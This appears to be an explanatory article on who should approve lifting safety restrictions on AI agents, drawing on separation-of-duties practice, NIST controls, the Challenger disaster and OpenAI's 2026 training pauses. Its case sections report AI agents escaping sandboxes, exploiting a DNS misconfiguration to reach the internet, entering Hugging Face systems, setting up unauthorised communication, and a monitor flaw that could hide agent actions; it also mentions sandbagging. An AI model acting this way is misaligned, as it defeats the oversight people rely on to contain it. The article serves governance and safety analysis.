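# Who may lift restrictions on an AI system: separation of duties and seniority thresholds

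## What does it mean to step an AI system down from restricted operation?

An AI system is in restricted operation when, because of a safety concern, it runs with fewer permissions, less access or closer supervision than normal, or does not run at all. An operator may impose restrictions after an alarm, a worrying test result or an incident. Several AI developers paused training or testing of their own models for such reasons in 2026. Most restrictions are temporary, so the organisation has to decide who may lift them.

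A step-down, or de-escalation, eases or ends a restriction on an AI system, in one step or several. The term is easy to misread, partly because security writers also use "down" for tightening. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, recommends that operators "downgrade autonomy" when an agent misbehaves. The imposer is the person, team or automated process that puts a restriction in place. The approver is the person or body whose consent the organisation needs before anyone lifts the restriction.

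### The ladder of restricted states

Most of the practical questions concern AI agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them run commands, edit files and send requests to other software. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), an agent's reach depends on its credentials, its file permissions, the network routes open to it and the services that will act on its behalf. An operator restricts the agent by taking some of these away, and the resulting states can be roughly ordered from loosest to tightest.

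| State | What the agent can do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Full permissions | Reads, writes and uses the network within its normal limits, without asking | Check the work afterwards, if at all |
| Supervised actions | Prepares any action, but carries out the consequential ones only with consent | Approve or refuse each such action |
| Read-only access | Reads files and logs and suggests changes, but makes none | Make the changes themselves, if they agree |
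| Isolation | Runs in a sealed environment with no route to outside networks or other systems | Study its behaviour and control what goes in and out |
| Pause | Nothing | Investigate, using the state the agent left behind |

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents that manage computing clusters, sorts an agent's tools into four tiers (observe, propose, act, destroy) and sets a rule for each tier in each environment. On live production systems, the agent may read freely and propose changes for a person to review and merge, but it needs approval to change anything directly and cannot delete at all. In the development environment, the same agent needs approval only to delete. An agent can therefore have different permissions in two environments without anything having gone wrong, so "restricted" only has meaning relative to what is normal for that agent in that environment.

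Emergency schemes also bundle the rungs. In *SoK*, the response to an anomaly is to pause the tools through which the agent acts, switch it to dry runs, require human approval, revoke its short-lived credentials and limit outgoing traffic, while preserving the session for investigators. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) is a plan for cases in which an AI system escapes human control. The lowest class on its escalation ladder for adversarial incidents combines enhanced monitoring with the isolation of targeted systems. Isolation is therefore near the mild end of that ladder, although it is near the severe end of the table above. The order of the rungs is a convenience. In any scheme, an operator can usually lift bundled restrictions one at a time, and each removal is a separate decision.

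Read-only access also carries risks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends it as the default, but advises operators to design read and write boundaries separately, since an agent that can change nothing may still read sensitive material. If the agent also has a network connection, it may be able to send that material out. Tight restrictions can cause problems too. The same work cites a practitioner's account in which overly narrow permissions left agents reasoning from an incomplete view, while broad ones let small mistakes do large damage. Its direct support for containment comes from two practitioner anecdotes, so the right level of restriction is not yet established.

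Many products do not offer every level of restriction. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 deployed agents, found documented pause or stop mechanisms for 20 of them. The other ten may have undocumented ones. On some enterprise platforms, the operator could only stop every agent or withdraw the deployment. These platforms had no intermediate levels, so the operator could only lift restrictions completely.

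Where intermediate levels of restriction exist, restoring a system need not mean reversing the steps that restricted it. Han and Boyle (2026), in *From Emergence to Reversibility*, a position paper on systems of many cooperating agents, describe a delivery network that reopens a region after a closure. The network can reuse route knowledge that people still trust, reject approvals that date from before the closure, and hand execution to a newly constrained dispatcher. They count the restoration a success if useful service returns, the remaining risk stays under a ceiling, and the next restriction would still work. They define risk as the worst-case probability of a specified forbidden effect over a fixed period, allowing for how the agents might adapt. Putting everything back exactly as it was would restore the service but might well fail to meet the other two conditions.

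### A coding agent loses its access at 02:00

Suppose a software company runs a coding agent that repairs failing tests overnight. The agent can read and change the company's code and can reach a short list of network addresses. At 02:00 an automated monitor detects that the agent has tried to contact an outside server that is not on the list. The monitor flags the attempt and cuts the agent's network and write access. The agent can still read the code, which puts it somewhere between read-only access and isolation. The product team wants it repairing tests again by morning.

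At that point, nobody knows why the agent did it. It may have needed a software package from a site that nobody had thought to permit. Someone may have planted an instruction in a file telling it to send code out. Or it may have been trying to get around its limits. Cutting its access was reasonable in all three cases, but restoring full access is reasonable only in the first, harmless case.

A company asked to lift restrictions on an AI agent has several options. It could restore write access and have a person review each change, open the network to one package site only, return the agent to full permissions, or keep the restrictions in place until somebody has read the logs. These options carry different risks, and there is no reason to assume the same person should approve them all.

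*Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026), a paper by Google security staff, describes a system along these lines that distinguishes challenges from containments. A challenge interrupts an action and requires a written reason, a touch of a security key, or a manager's approval. A containment revokes some or all of an actor's access, and in the vast majority of cases software makes that decision without a human. Some containments end when the actor passes a challenge, but others last until the security team lifts them, perhaps after interviewing the user and the user's manager.

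For the coding agent, the challenge route might let an engineer on the product team touch a key at 02:05 and continue working. The security-team route would make the product team wait for someone outside the team. Valente and Zalewski present a vision and report no results, so their paper is evidence of how one large operator thinks about lifting restrictions, but not of which route works better.

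### Separation of duties, dual control and seniority thresholds

Rules for this situation involve three controls that people often confuse. Separation of duties assigns the steps of a sensitive task to different people so that no one person or process can complete it alone. Dual control, also called the "two-person rule" or "four-eyes principle", requires two authorised people to act together on one step. A seniority threshold is the lowest rank or body that may approve a given step-down.

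A company can require separation of duties, a second signature or a minimum rank without requiring the others. Suppose the company's only rule is that whoever cut the agent's access may not restore it. If the monitor made the cut, a junior engineer on the night shift can restore everything alone with a single command.

Suppose instead that two engineers must enter their credentials together to cut or restore the agent's permissions. The monitor now only raises the alarm. The two engineers on duty cut the permissions at 02:10, and the same two restore them at 06:00. Both changes meet the dual control requirement, but nobody else has reviewed the decision, and both engineers may be in their first year at the company.

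Under a third rule, only the head of engineering may change the permissions. She takes the call at 02:10, orders the cut, and reverses it herself at 06:00. This rule sets a high seniority threshold but allows one person to both impose and lift the restriction.

A company can combine all three, for example by letting the monitor cut access and requiring the head of security and one other engineer to restore it jointly. But even a combination doesn't ensure that approvers are independent, meaning that they neither gain from lifting the restrictions nor report to someone who does. The junior engineer on the night shift can satisfy the separation rule and still belong to the product team that wants its agent back.

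*Internal Routine and Controls*, a chapter in the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's manual for bank examiners, has separate entries for segregation of duties (the usual banking term for separation of duties), joint custody (its term for dual control), and the limits that a board sets on what each officer or committee may approve. According to the manual, segregation occurs when a transaction takes two or more individuals to complete, which could equally describe dual control, but the examples make the difference clear. A loan officer should do no more than one of three things: make a loan, pay out the money, or accept the repayments. A vault under joint custody requires two people for the single act of opening it, each holding a different key or half of the combination.

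The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes the same distinction for computer systems. Its catalogue of safeguards, SP 800-53, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, lists dual authorisation separately from separation of duties. It suggests rotating the people who hold dual-authorisation duties to make collusion harder. It also tells organisations to consider the risk of requiring two approvals when safety demands an immediate response. In the coding-agent case, that warning applies to the cut at 02:00, when finding two people takes time and code may be leaking. It applies much less at 06:00, when waiting mainly delays the product team's start.

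### From bookkeeping to AC-5

Separation of duties comes from bookkeeping, but it is unclear when the practice began. A fact sheet from the City of Springfield, Massachusetts, *Interesting facts about Internal Auditing*, dates double-entry bookkeeping to the 13th century and suggests that auditors working for kings and merchants before the 15th century may have separated duties to catch theft, though it is a weak source for medieval practice. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) also traces the principle to accounting and financial workflow, and says it predates computing by centuries. Jing's design for AI agents is named after the Three Departments of imperial China, in which one office drafted, another reviewed and another executed.

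Computer security adopted separation of duties late because much of its early work dealt with secrecy. The US Department of Defense's criteria for systems that protect classified information, for example, mainly dealt with who could read what. In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, Clark and Wilson (1987) argued that businesses care first about integrity, which means keeping records correct and free of improper changes. Their policy, based on commercial data-processing practice, has two main parts. Users may change important data only through "well-formed transactions", which are approved procedures that keep the data consistent. The organisation must also separate duties, with the basic rule that a person who may certify such a procedure may not also run it. For the coding agent, the engineer who signs off the script that restores access would not be allowed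 to run it on the live system.

The paper prompted a workshop at Bentley College in Massachusetts that October, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, but it did not settle how to write the rules. The consultants Nash and Poland later examined a commercial product widely used to protect financial transactions. It had a sensible separation policy but still failed Clark and Wilson's rules. They also gave a real commercial example of dynamic separation, in which a person's right to take one step depends on who took an earlier one. Lifting restrictions usually calls for dynamic separation. An engineer who cuts one agent's access on Monday may still approve another agent's return on Tuesday, because the rule only has to stop her from undoing her own cut.

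Separation of duties is control AC-5 in the current NIST catalogue. The organisation must identify and document the duties it wants to separate, then define access rights on its systems to support the separation. According to NIST, the control is meant to address the abuse of authorised privileges and reduce the risk that someone could act maliciously without colluding with others. One of NIST's examples is that staff who administer access controls should not also administer the audit functions.

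AC-5 leaves the list of duties to the operator and does not single out lifting a restriction, so the operator has to add it. The software company could list "restrict the coding agent" and "restore the coding agent" as separate duties. It would then allow the monitor's account to cut access but not restore it, and the approver's account to restore access but not edit the monitor's logs.

The wording also refers to duties "of individuals", but here a program imposes the restriction. NIST plans to publish overlays, which adapt the catalogue to particular kinds of system, for single agents and groups of agents. On 20 October 2026, NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, offered an annotated outline for predictive AI but no draft for agents. A presidential order had just replaced "artificial intelligence" in the page's title with "super intelligence".

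### Lifting as a sensitive transaction

Lifting a restriction, like paying out a loan, involves five jobs: requesting it, judging the evidence, approving it, changing the permissions and keeping the record. It gives power to a system that recently set off an alarm, and a wrong decision can do permanent damage, since the company cannot take back code that has left it. If the product team's manager does all five jobs, the company will learn of a mistake only after it has had consequences.

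Bank account holds are a close counterpart. The FDIC manual describes automated holds, on dormant accounts for example, that let a teller open the account for a customer but require a second person to authorise a transaction. Whenever anyone adds or removes a hold, the system should automatically print a report for a designated reviewer who was not involved in the change. Because this review happens after the change, it may suit a dormant account better than an AI agent with a network connection.

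For AI systems, Han and Boyle propose, as a default for debate, that organisations separate the right to restrict from the right to restore. Restrictions that the organisation has authorised in advance, and that target a specified risk, would take effect at once and be reviewed afterwards. Restoration would first need new evidence and independent approval. Han and Boyle give an argument for the proposal, but no experiment has tested it yet. In the coding agent example, the monitor could still cut access at 02:00 without waiting for approval, but it could not restore access. The product team could request restoration and submit evidence, such as a log showing which package the agent had tried to fetch, but someone outside the team would decide.

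## Who lifts restrictions at AI developers today?

Han and Boyle would require independent approval before anyone restores a restricted system. OpenAI's main published safety policies contain no such rule. Under its written rules, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision about a dangerous model. Those rules mainly cover launches, but OpenAI also paused parts of its own research at least three times between July and September 2026. Neither the company's main account of the summer pauses nor the press reports of the autumn restart identify who allowed the work to resume.

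OpenAI is a useful case because it published its rules first and then had to restart its own systems while it was losing research time to the delays. Other developers may handle restarts differently.

### The chief executive has the last word

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a policy for AI capabilities that could cause severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research, and it sets two thresholds in each area. A model with High capability significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before deploying it. A model with Critical capability could create an unprecedented threat, so OpenAI must also have safeguards in place while developing it.

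Before OpenAI launches a model, staff test it and report on what it can do and how well the planned safeguards work. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reviews these reports. It can recommend deployment, ask for more tests, or call for stronger safeguards or different conditions. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk.

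OpenAI has one group judge the evidence and leaves approval to its leadership. The separation is weak, because leadership can decide without the group. OpenAI says this explicitly and adds that the group has no ability to "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. Requiring leadership's approval puts the seniority threshold about as high as management can set it, but the approver is not independent, because a chief executive is responsible for revenue and launch dates and gains when a restricted model returns to use.

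A reasonable case for this arrangement is that one identifiable person is accountable for the outcome, and disagreement among advisers cannot stall the company. The board of directors serves as a check on the chief executive. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. But the chief executive does not need the board's consent in advance, so the board, like the bank reviewer who reads a printout of changed account holds, acts after the fact. That may be too late for an AI agent with network access.

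It is also unclear whether a request to lift a restriction would reach the advisory group. The framework applies to new or updated deployments that might cross a capability threshold and whose risks no existing safeguards report covers. Suppose OpenAI approved an agent with network access, cut that access after an alarm, and now wants to restore it. The restored agent would match the description the group already reviewed, so on paper OpenAI would be deploying nothing new. OpenAI promises to review its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they are not working as expected, and an alarm might count as such evidence, but the company does not promise to keep the restriction in place until the review is over.

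If a risk develops rapidly, the framework also lets OpenAI ask the group to process a report urgently, and the chair should coordinate with leadership on an immediate response. This could help OpenAI impose a restriction quickly, but the framework has no matching procedure for lifting one.

### When OpenAI may ease its safeguards

The framework contains one restriction with a stated end. If a model reaches the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard, which OpenAI itself writes. The framework also requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development, but OpenAI's own leadership decides whether they are good enough.

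This provision became relevant on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI determined that Astra, then an unreleased model, might have critical cyber capability. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 18 August it was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

In the meantime, OpenAI required its strictest security safeguards for all Astra work. Some Astra training and testing met the new requirements, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the same day. A significant number of other workloads (research jobs such as training runs and evaluations) remained paused until engineers could move them to more secure environments. OpenAI had defined its stronger security requirements only in the preceding weeks. This timing may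 have been unavoidable with a new kind of model, but it meant that outsiders had no settled standard for checking the decision to let a job run.

The most explicit rule on lowering safeguards in OpenAI's framework concerns competition. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own requirements, because its restraint would then prevent less harm. It must first rigorously confirm what the other developer has done. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to show that they are.

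This rule would be little help to someone deciding whether to restart a paused system, since a competitor's recklessness does not show whether OpenAI has fixed its own problem. The duty to tell the public is useful, though, and the framework does not require it for a restart. The rule is weak because OpenAI assesses every condition itself and stands to gain if it finds them satisfied.

The framework comes closest to separation of duties in its appendix on security. For models with High capability, OpenAI says it will limit access in line with that principle, and that more than one person should review and approve changes to critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to meet legal requirements, also lists multi-party approval among the protections for unreleased models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

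If OpenAI counts the network barrier around its training computers as critical infrastructure, reopening it already takes more than one person. But that requirement applies to the technical change, so an engineer and a reviewer could meet it while carrying out a decision to restore access that one executive had made alone.

### The public incident plan

An incident is the most likely reason for a restriction, so an incident plan is a natural place to name who can approve lifting it. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Frontier Governance Framework summarises a longer AI Safety Incident Response Plan. Monitors, employees, users, regulators or the press may report a possible incident. Staff assess its severity and notify the right teams. Response teams then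 contain the incident and investigate its cause, scope and impact. Afterwards, OpenAI makes longer-term repairs, holds a retrospective if needed, and reports to the authorities where the law requires it.

In the summary, OpenAI does not say who restores service or what that person must see first. Elsewhere in the document, it says that a model whose remaining risk is acceptable may be approved for continued development and internal use, but it does not name the approver there either. It refers readers back to the Preparedness Framework for details of how it governs deployment, and under that framework the chief executive decides.

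Two of OpenAI's commitments could still help an approver. OpenAI documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might fail. If an incident meets one of those conditions, the approver knows which part of the reasoning to revise. For models covered by the EU's AI Act, OpenAI will also complete a new risk assessment and update its report on the model, as appropriate, if it has reasonable grounds to think that something, such as a serious incident, has materially undermined the original reasoning. But OpenAI does not say that a restricted model must stay restricted until it finishes the assessment.

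In 2023, O'Brien, Ee and Williams, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposed an incident-response framework for deployed models. Neilon (2024), in *From Crisis to Control*, lists its four stages as prepare; monitor and analyse; execute; and recovery and follow-up. During preparation, the company decides which events will trigger a response and writes a playbook that assigns roles, responsibilities and channels of communication. The company could also name the approver for each kind of restart in the playbook, before anybody has a stake in a particular restart.

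### The summer pauses

In July 2026, AI agents in one of OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations got around restrictions meant to keep them off the internet. They exploited weaknesses in shared research infrastructure, set up unauthorised ways to communicate, and entered systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*.

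OpenAI responded by pausing inference (running a trained model to get output) on its research computers for any job where a frontier model could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It lifted the pause in steps, fairly quickly restoring a more limited and secure way for models to execute code, then reviewing the workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume. Some resumed under the new controls, while others needed further changes.

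Lifting the restrictions in stages was sensible, because a mistake about one workload need not expose the rest, and the first jobs to return could reveal problems before the others followed. It also required many separate decisions. The chief executive could hardly have examined each one, so somebody more junior probably made most of them. OpenAI does not say who, or whether the researchers waiting for a job to resume had a say in the decision. Leniency was tempting because, by OpenAI's own account, meeting the new standards involved great cost and delayed frontier research.

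When planning the return of the paused Astra work, OpenAI also chose to move safety and alignment workloads (alignment means making AI systems behave as their developers intend) to the new environments first. This order is attractive because those workloads may produce the safeguards that the other work needs before it can resume. But an experiment isn't safe just because its purpose is safety. A safety test may run the same model with the same tools as a commercial project, so it needs an equally careful approver.

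OpenAI also paused, for two weeks, reinforcement learning (RL) training of the latest models it intended to deploy. In RL training, a model acts, a grader scores the result, and the training process adjusts the model towards higher scores. During the pause, OpenAI hardened its research environments, tested them by attacking them, and extended its monitoring. It does not say whether it had to finish this work before restarting training or just used the time to do it.

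OpenAI treated its largest planned RL run more strictly. On 18 August that run was still on hold while the company trained smaller models, evaluated their behaviour and checked its safeguards, because it wanted more evidence of alignment before going ahead. Small runs are a good place to start because they are cheaper to stop and probably less dangerous, but they may be a poor guide to a larger run if new behaviour appears only in more capable models.

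OpenAI reported that one new model could pursue an objective through repeated attempts over a long period. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying, and sometimes looked for ways to act outside its sandbox, the sealed environment where it ran. An hour of good behaviour after a restart is weaker evidence about a model like this than about one that gives up at the first obstacle.

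### The 30-minute rule

The August post also describes how OpenAI now decides to stop a suspicious run. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every step of its output and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system detecting something concerning.

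If the monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can determine conclusively within 30 minutes that the flag is false. Once a model is at least as capable as OpenAI's Sol, this monitoring is required for all RL training and for evaluations that use tools. For Astra, it covers every use of the model with tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used by the inference it monitors.

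The rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, because teams that are still unsure after half an hour have to stop the run, even if it is expensive and the alarm is probably harmless. That is a good default, but its strength depends partly on whether all three teams must agree that a flag is false, which OpenAI does not say. If they must, a single doubtful security engineer could force a pause. If one team can clear the flag for everyone, the researchers who want the run to continue might be able to clear it themselves.

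Suppose the monitoring system flags something at 02:00 during a training run. If OpenAI meets its targets, the alert goes out by 02:30 and the teams pause the run by 03:00. At 06:00 they find that the detector misread a harmless command. The same people would naturally then resume the run, so they would have both imposed the restriction and approved lifting it, like the two engineers on duty in the coding-agent example.

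A true alarm is harder to deal with because the only ground the rule gives for letting activity continue is proof that the flag is false. If the model did break out, the run can resume only on some other ground, for example that engineers have closed the hole. Someone has to judge whether the repair is good enough and whether the model might find another way out. OpenAI does not say in the post who makes that judgement. It could be the teams that imposed the pause, the chief executive on the Safety Advisory Group's advice, or a manager in the research organisation. These candidates differ greatly in seniority and independence.

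### The September escape and the October restart

In September, an OpenAI model in training reached the live internet by exploiting a faulty setting in the domain name system (DNS), which translates website names into network addresses. OpenAI's new monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a human responder began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

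Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that the model kept running for two and a half hours after the flag, and that an automatic shutdown system that should have ended the run failed. Forkast is a trade publication, so its timing should be treated with some caution. If the timing is right and the alert was of the highest priority, the run continued for about two hours after the teams should have paused it. Reaching the internet from a sealed training environment seems to meet the test for that priority. Fast detection is of limited value if nobody then stops the run. Business Today's account, in which early detection let the team investigate during training, leaves out this problem.

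The escape also casts doubt on how OpenAI ended its summer pauses. OpenAI had hardened its environments after the Hugging Face attack and then let training resume, but Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the upgrades proved insufficient. The evidence behind those restarts was not strong enough to rule out another escape within weeks. Whoever approved them was not necessarily careless, since a careful approver can also miss a faulty DNS setting.

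OpenAI stopped RL training and internal inference of its frontier models, then resumed both on 1 October, after 11 days. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's account of its work during the pause. Teams of AI agents tried to break out of the restricted environments, and found unknown flaws in open-source software and wrong settings in OpenAI's own services. They used these to escape sandboxes, move between systems, reach the live internet, and communicate with agents from which OpenAI had meant to isolate them. OpenAI then repaired the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems.

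One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data-compression tool, and could have let attackers run code on other people's systems. Brotli's developers had fixed the error in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version at the time, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

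This is better evidence than a list of completed repairs, because the agents were looking for a way out and found weaknesses that engineers had missed. But a search that keeps finding new weaknesses gives little assurance that none are left. An approver would want to know how long the agents went on attacking the repaired system without success, and the press reports don't include this. In the statement that The Tribune quotes, OpenAI claimed only that its tests had found no easy way to get online that the monitors would have missed. There could still be routes that take real effort, or that the monitors would detect. In September the monitors detected the model's access within 15 minutes, but the model apparently stayed online for hours.

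OpenAI tested the boundaries by having its strongest models attack them, according to *Securing our frontier model training environment*, its post on the restart. The Preparedness Framework lists "sandbagging" as a possible danger, meaning that a model behaves differently in a safety evaluation than in real conditions. A model that did this while testing containment could leave a hole unreported. The press reports contain no sign that this happened, and the models did find serious flaws. Even so, tests by a company's own models are not independent evidence, so an approver should also want some attacks by people or by another organisation's tools.

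When OpenAI ended the pause, it brought the models back without access to the live internet, so their training environment was more restricted than before. This lowered the stakes of the decision, because whoever approved the restart did not also have to vouch for the models' behaviour online.

The table shows who made these decisions and on what evidence. The first three rows are based on OpenAI's August post, and the last on press reports of the October restart.

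| Restriction | Who imposed it | Who lifted it, and at what level | Evidence described | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference with code or internet tools, after the July incident | OpenAI; person or team not stated | Not stated | Review of each workload against new controls | Not stated |
| Two-week pause in RL training of models meant for deployment | OpenAI; person or team not stated | Not stated | Hardened and tested environments, wider monitoring | Not stated |
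| Astra workloads that fell short of the new security requirements | OpenAI; person or team not stated | Not stated; many still paused on 18 August | Move to an environment that meets the requirements | Not stated |
| RL training and internal inference of frontier models, September to 1 October | OpenAI; press reports name no person or team | Press reports name no person or body | Attacks by AI agents, repairs, better monitoring and shutdown | Press reports mention none for the restart |

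OpenAI may have an internal rule that its public documents don't mention. Somebody at the company decided which workloads could resume in July, and the full incident response plan may specify who has that authority. The Safety Advisory Group may have reviewed every restart. But without a published rule or a named approver, nobody outside the company can tell whether the same people imposed and ended a pause, or whether those who ended it had a project waiting to resume.

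### Safety cases and approved jobs

On 28 September, three days before training resumed, OpenAI proposed a stricter requirement for future runs. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier RL training run. A safety case is a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about risk, of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI says it is building towards safety cases, but admits they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

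The word "continuing" extends the requirement to runs that have already begun. A safety case would also give an approver something definite to judge. After the September escape, for example, it would have needed to include the claim that the model could not reach the internet, the tests behind that claim, and an account of what would happen if the claim were wrong. The approver could then look for the weakest step in the argument. A written argument also makes it easier to hold somebody responsible later. But documentation alone gives no one the power to refuse a restart, which depends on who must accept the safety case and whether that person can reject it.

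By November, OpenAI had built part of this into Control Room, a new system that tracks research jobs and can cut off their access to model output. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), every research job in which a model acts as an agent must be linked to an approved safety case. Each job receives a unique identifier when it starts, and Control Room checks it whenever the job requests model output. Once someone orders a stop, the job loses access to model output within 35 seconds. If Control Room is unavailable, all requests fail.

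Either a researcher or a monitoring system can stop a job, according to CIOL, so imposing a restriction takes very little authority. It is less clear who can lift one. Raj's account does not describe a way to revive a terminated job, name the person who approves safety cases, or specify whether a researcher could start a new job, with a new identifier, under the same safety case. If so, the researcher alone could undo the monitor's decision without formally lifting the restriction. OpenAI could prevent this by suspending the safety case whenever a monitor stops a job under it, and by having someone outside the research team reinstate it. CIOL notes that OpenAI has published no figures on how often it has used Control Room to stop jobs or how many of the alarms were false, so it is too early to tell how often the question of lifting a restriction comes up.

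OpenAI also requires a safety review when a model moves from research to internal use and again when it moves to the public, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026). These moves resemble a step-down, since a model gains access at each stage. OpenAI says its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's safety committee. The word "may" lets the company decide which cases its own advisers see. A mandatory review would be more reassuring for a restart after an escape.

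### What outside evaluators can do

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators access similar to that of employees, according to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*. A summer pilot gives some idea of what such access could involve. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety non-profits, each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. The researchers could examine internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied them on site, and they worked on company devices that never left the building.

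External evaluators found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. One would have let an agent hide hundreds of its actions from the monitors, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI later told the evaluators that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they said in October that they had not verified the fixes. Those fixes concerned the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, so the evaluators' statement does not cover the containment repairs made before the October restart.

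In the pilot, METR and Redwood found problems that OpenAI had missed. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. They could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. They said they expected greater transparency in future evaluations.

OpenAI's written policies give outsiders a similarly limited role. Under the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group may seek independent expert opinions, and OpenAI arranges outside tests when it judges that a deployment warrants them. These experts provide evidence, but leadership decides. Giving them employee-level access would not let them block a restart, because ordinary employees cannot block one either. An evaluator could do so only if OpenAI agreed to keep a system paused until the evaluator confirmed the repair. Neither CNA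 nor UA.News reports such an agreement.

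## Why should the one who imposes a restriction not be the one who lifts it?

In its public accounts of its 2026 pauses, OpenAI does not say whether the same people imposed and ended them. At NASA in the 1980s, one manager both imposed a restriction and waived it. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the Space Shuttle booster project, placed a constraint on future launches in July 1985, after erosion of a backup seal (an O-ring) in a booster rocket indicated that the main seal had failed. He then waived the constraint six consecutive times before Challenger's flight of January 1986, according to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. The officials at the two highest levels of the launch review did not know about the constraint or the waivers. A booster seal failed on Challenger's flight, and all seven crew members died.

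If each waiver had needed someone else's consent, Mulloy would have had to explain the seal problem to that person six times. That person might still have agreed, since managers at Mulloy's level believed there was ample margin to fly with some erosion. One accident isn't enough to decide whether to separate the two roles. There are five arguments for separating them, some much better than others.

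### Pressure falls on a known person

If the engineer who cut an AI agent's access can also restore it, everyone who wants the agent back knows to ask her. They can point to the losses the restriction causes every hour, while the harm it prevents may never appear. If she doesn't have the power to lift the restriction, she can simply tell them so.

The night before the Challenger launch provides an example of such pressure. Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised NASA in writing against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit. NASA asked it to reassess, and Thiokol's staff left the conference call to talk among themselves. In an account published by the Online Ethics Center, Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who opposed the launch, recalled that one executive told Bob Lund, the vice-president of engineering, to take off his "engineering hat" and put on his "management hat". Four senior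 executives then voted to launch, and the engineers had no vote. Thiokol's management later defended the reversal as the judgement of managers who all had technical backgrounds.

This example supports separation less than it first appears to, because there was already a second decision-maker. Thiokol raised the objection and withdrew it, but NASA still had to approve the launch. According to Boisjoly, NASA promptly accepted the new recommendation without any probing discussion. Separating the roles moves the pressure to someone else, which helps only if that person is independent. A trading desk that has reached its risk limit can lobby whoever has the power to raise it, as JPMorgan's did before its "London Whale" losses of 2012.

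A product team that expects a restriction to be hard to lift may also lobby against it before it is imposed. Automated monitoring doesn't fully prevent this, because the team can still pressure the person who sets the monitor's alarm thresholds.

### People defend their earlier decisions

An engineer who cut an agent's access at 02:00 and set the product team back a morning has a motive to believe the danger was real, because that would justify her decision. She may therefore keep the restriction in place too long. If she begins to suspect a false alarm, the same concern for her reputation may lead her to restore access quickly, with little evidence that the agent is safe, to keep the interruption short and avoid an awkward explanation.

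Because the bias can run in either direction, a company can't correct it by telling imposers to be stricter or more lenient. It can instead let someone with no earlier decision to defend decide whether to lift the restriction. Researchers have tested this idea in experiments on commitment. Mulloy's waivers fit the pattern, since each uneventful flight could have made the last waiver look sound and the next one easier to sign. But he may simply have shared his colleagues' belief that the seals had enough margin.

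A separate approver can become less neutral with each approval. Suppose a company returns an agent to full permissions in three steps and the same person approves each one. By the third step, she has two earlier approvals to defend and may explain away a new warning sign. If an alarm goes off during a staged return, it would be sensible to bring in someone who approved none of the earlier steps.

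### A single compromised account could undo its own safeguard

The security argument for separating the two roles applies even if everyone in them is trustworthy. If the same credential can cut an agent's access and restore it, anyone who steals that credential can switch off the safeguard. A programming error in the monitor could also switch it off.

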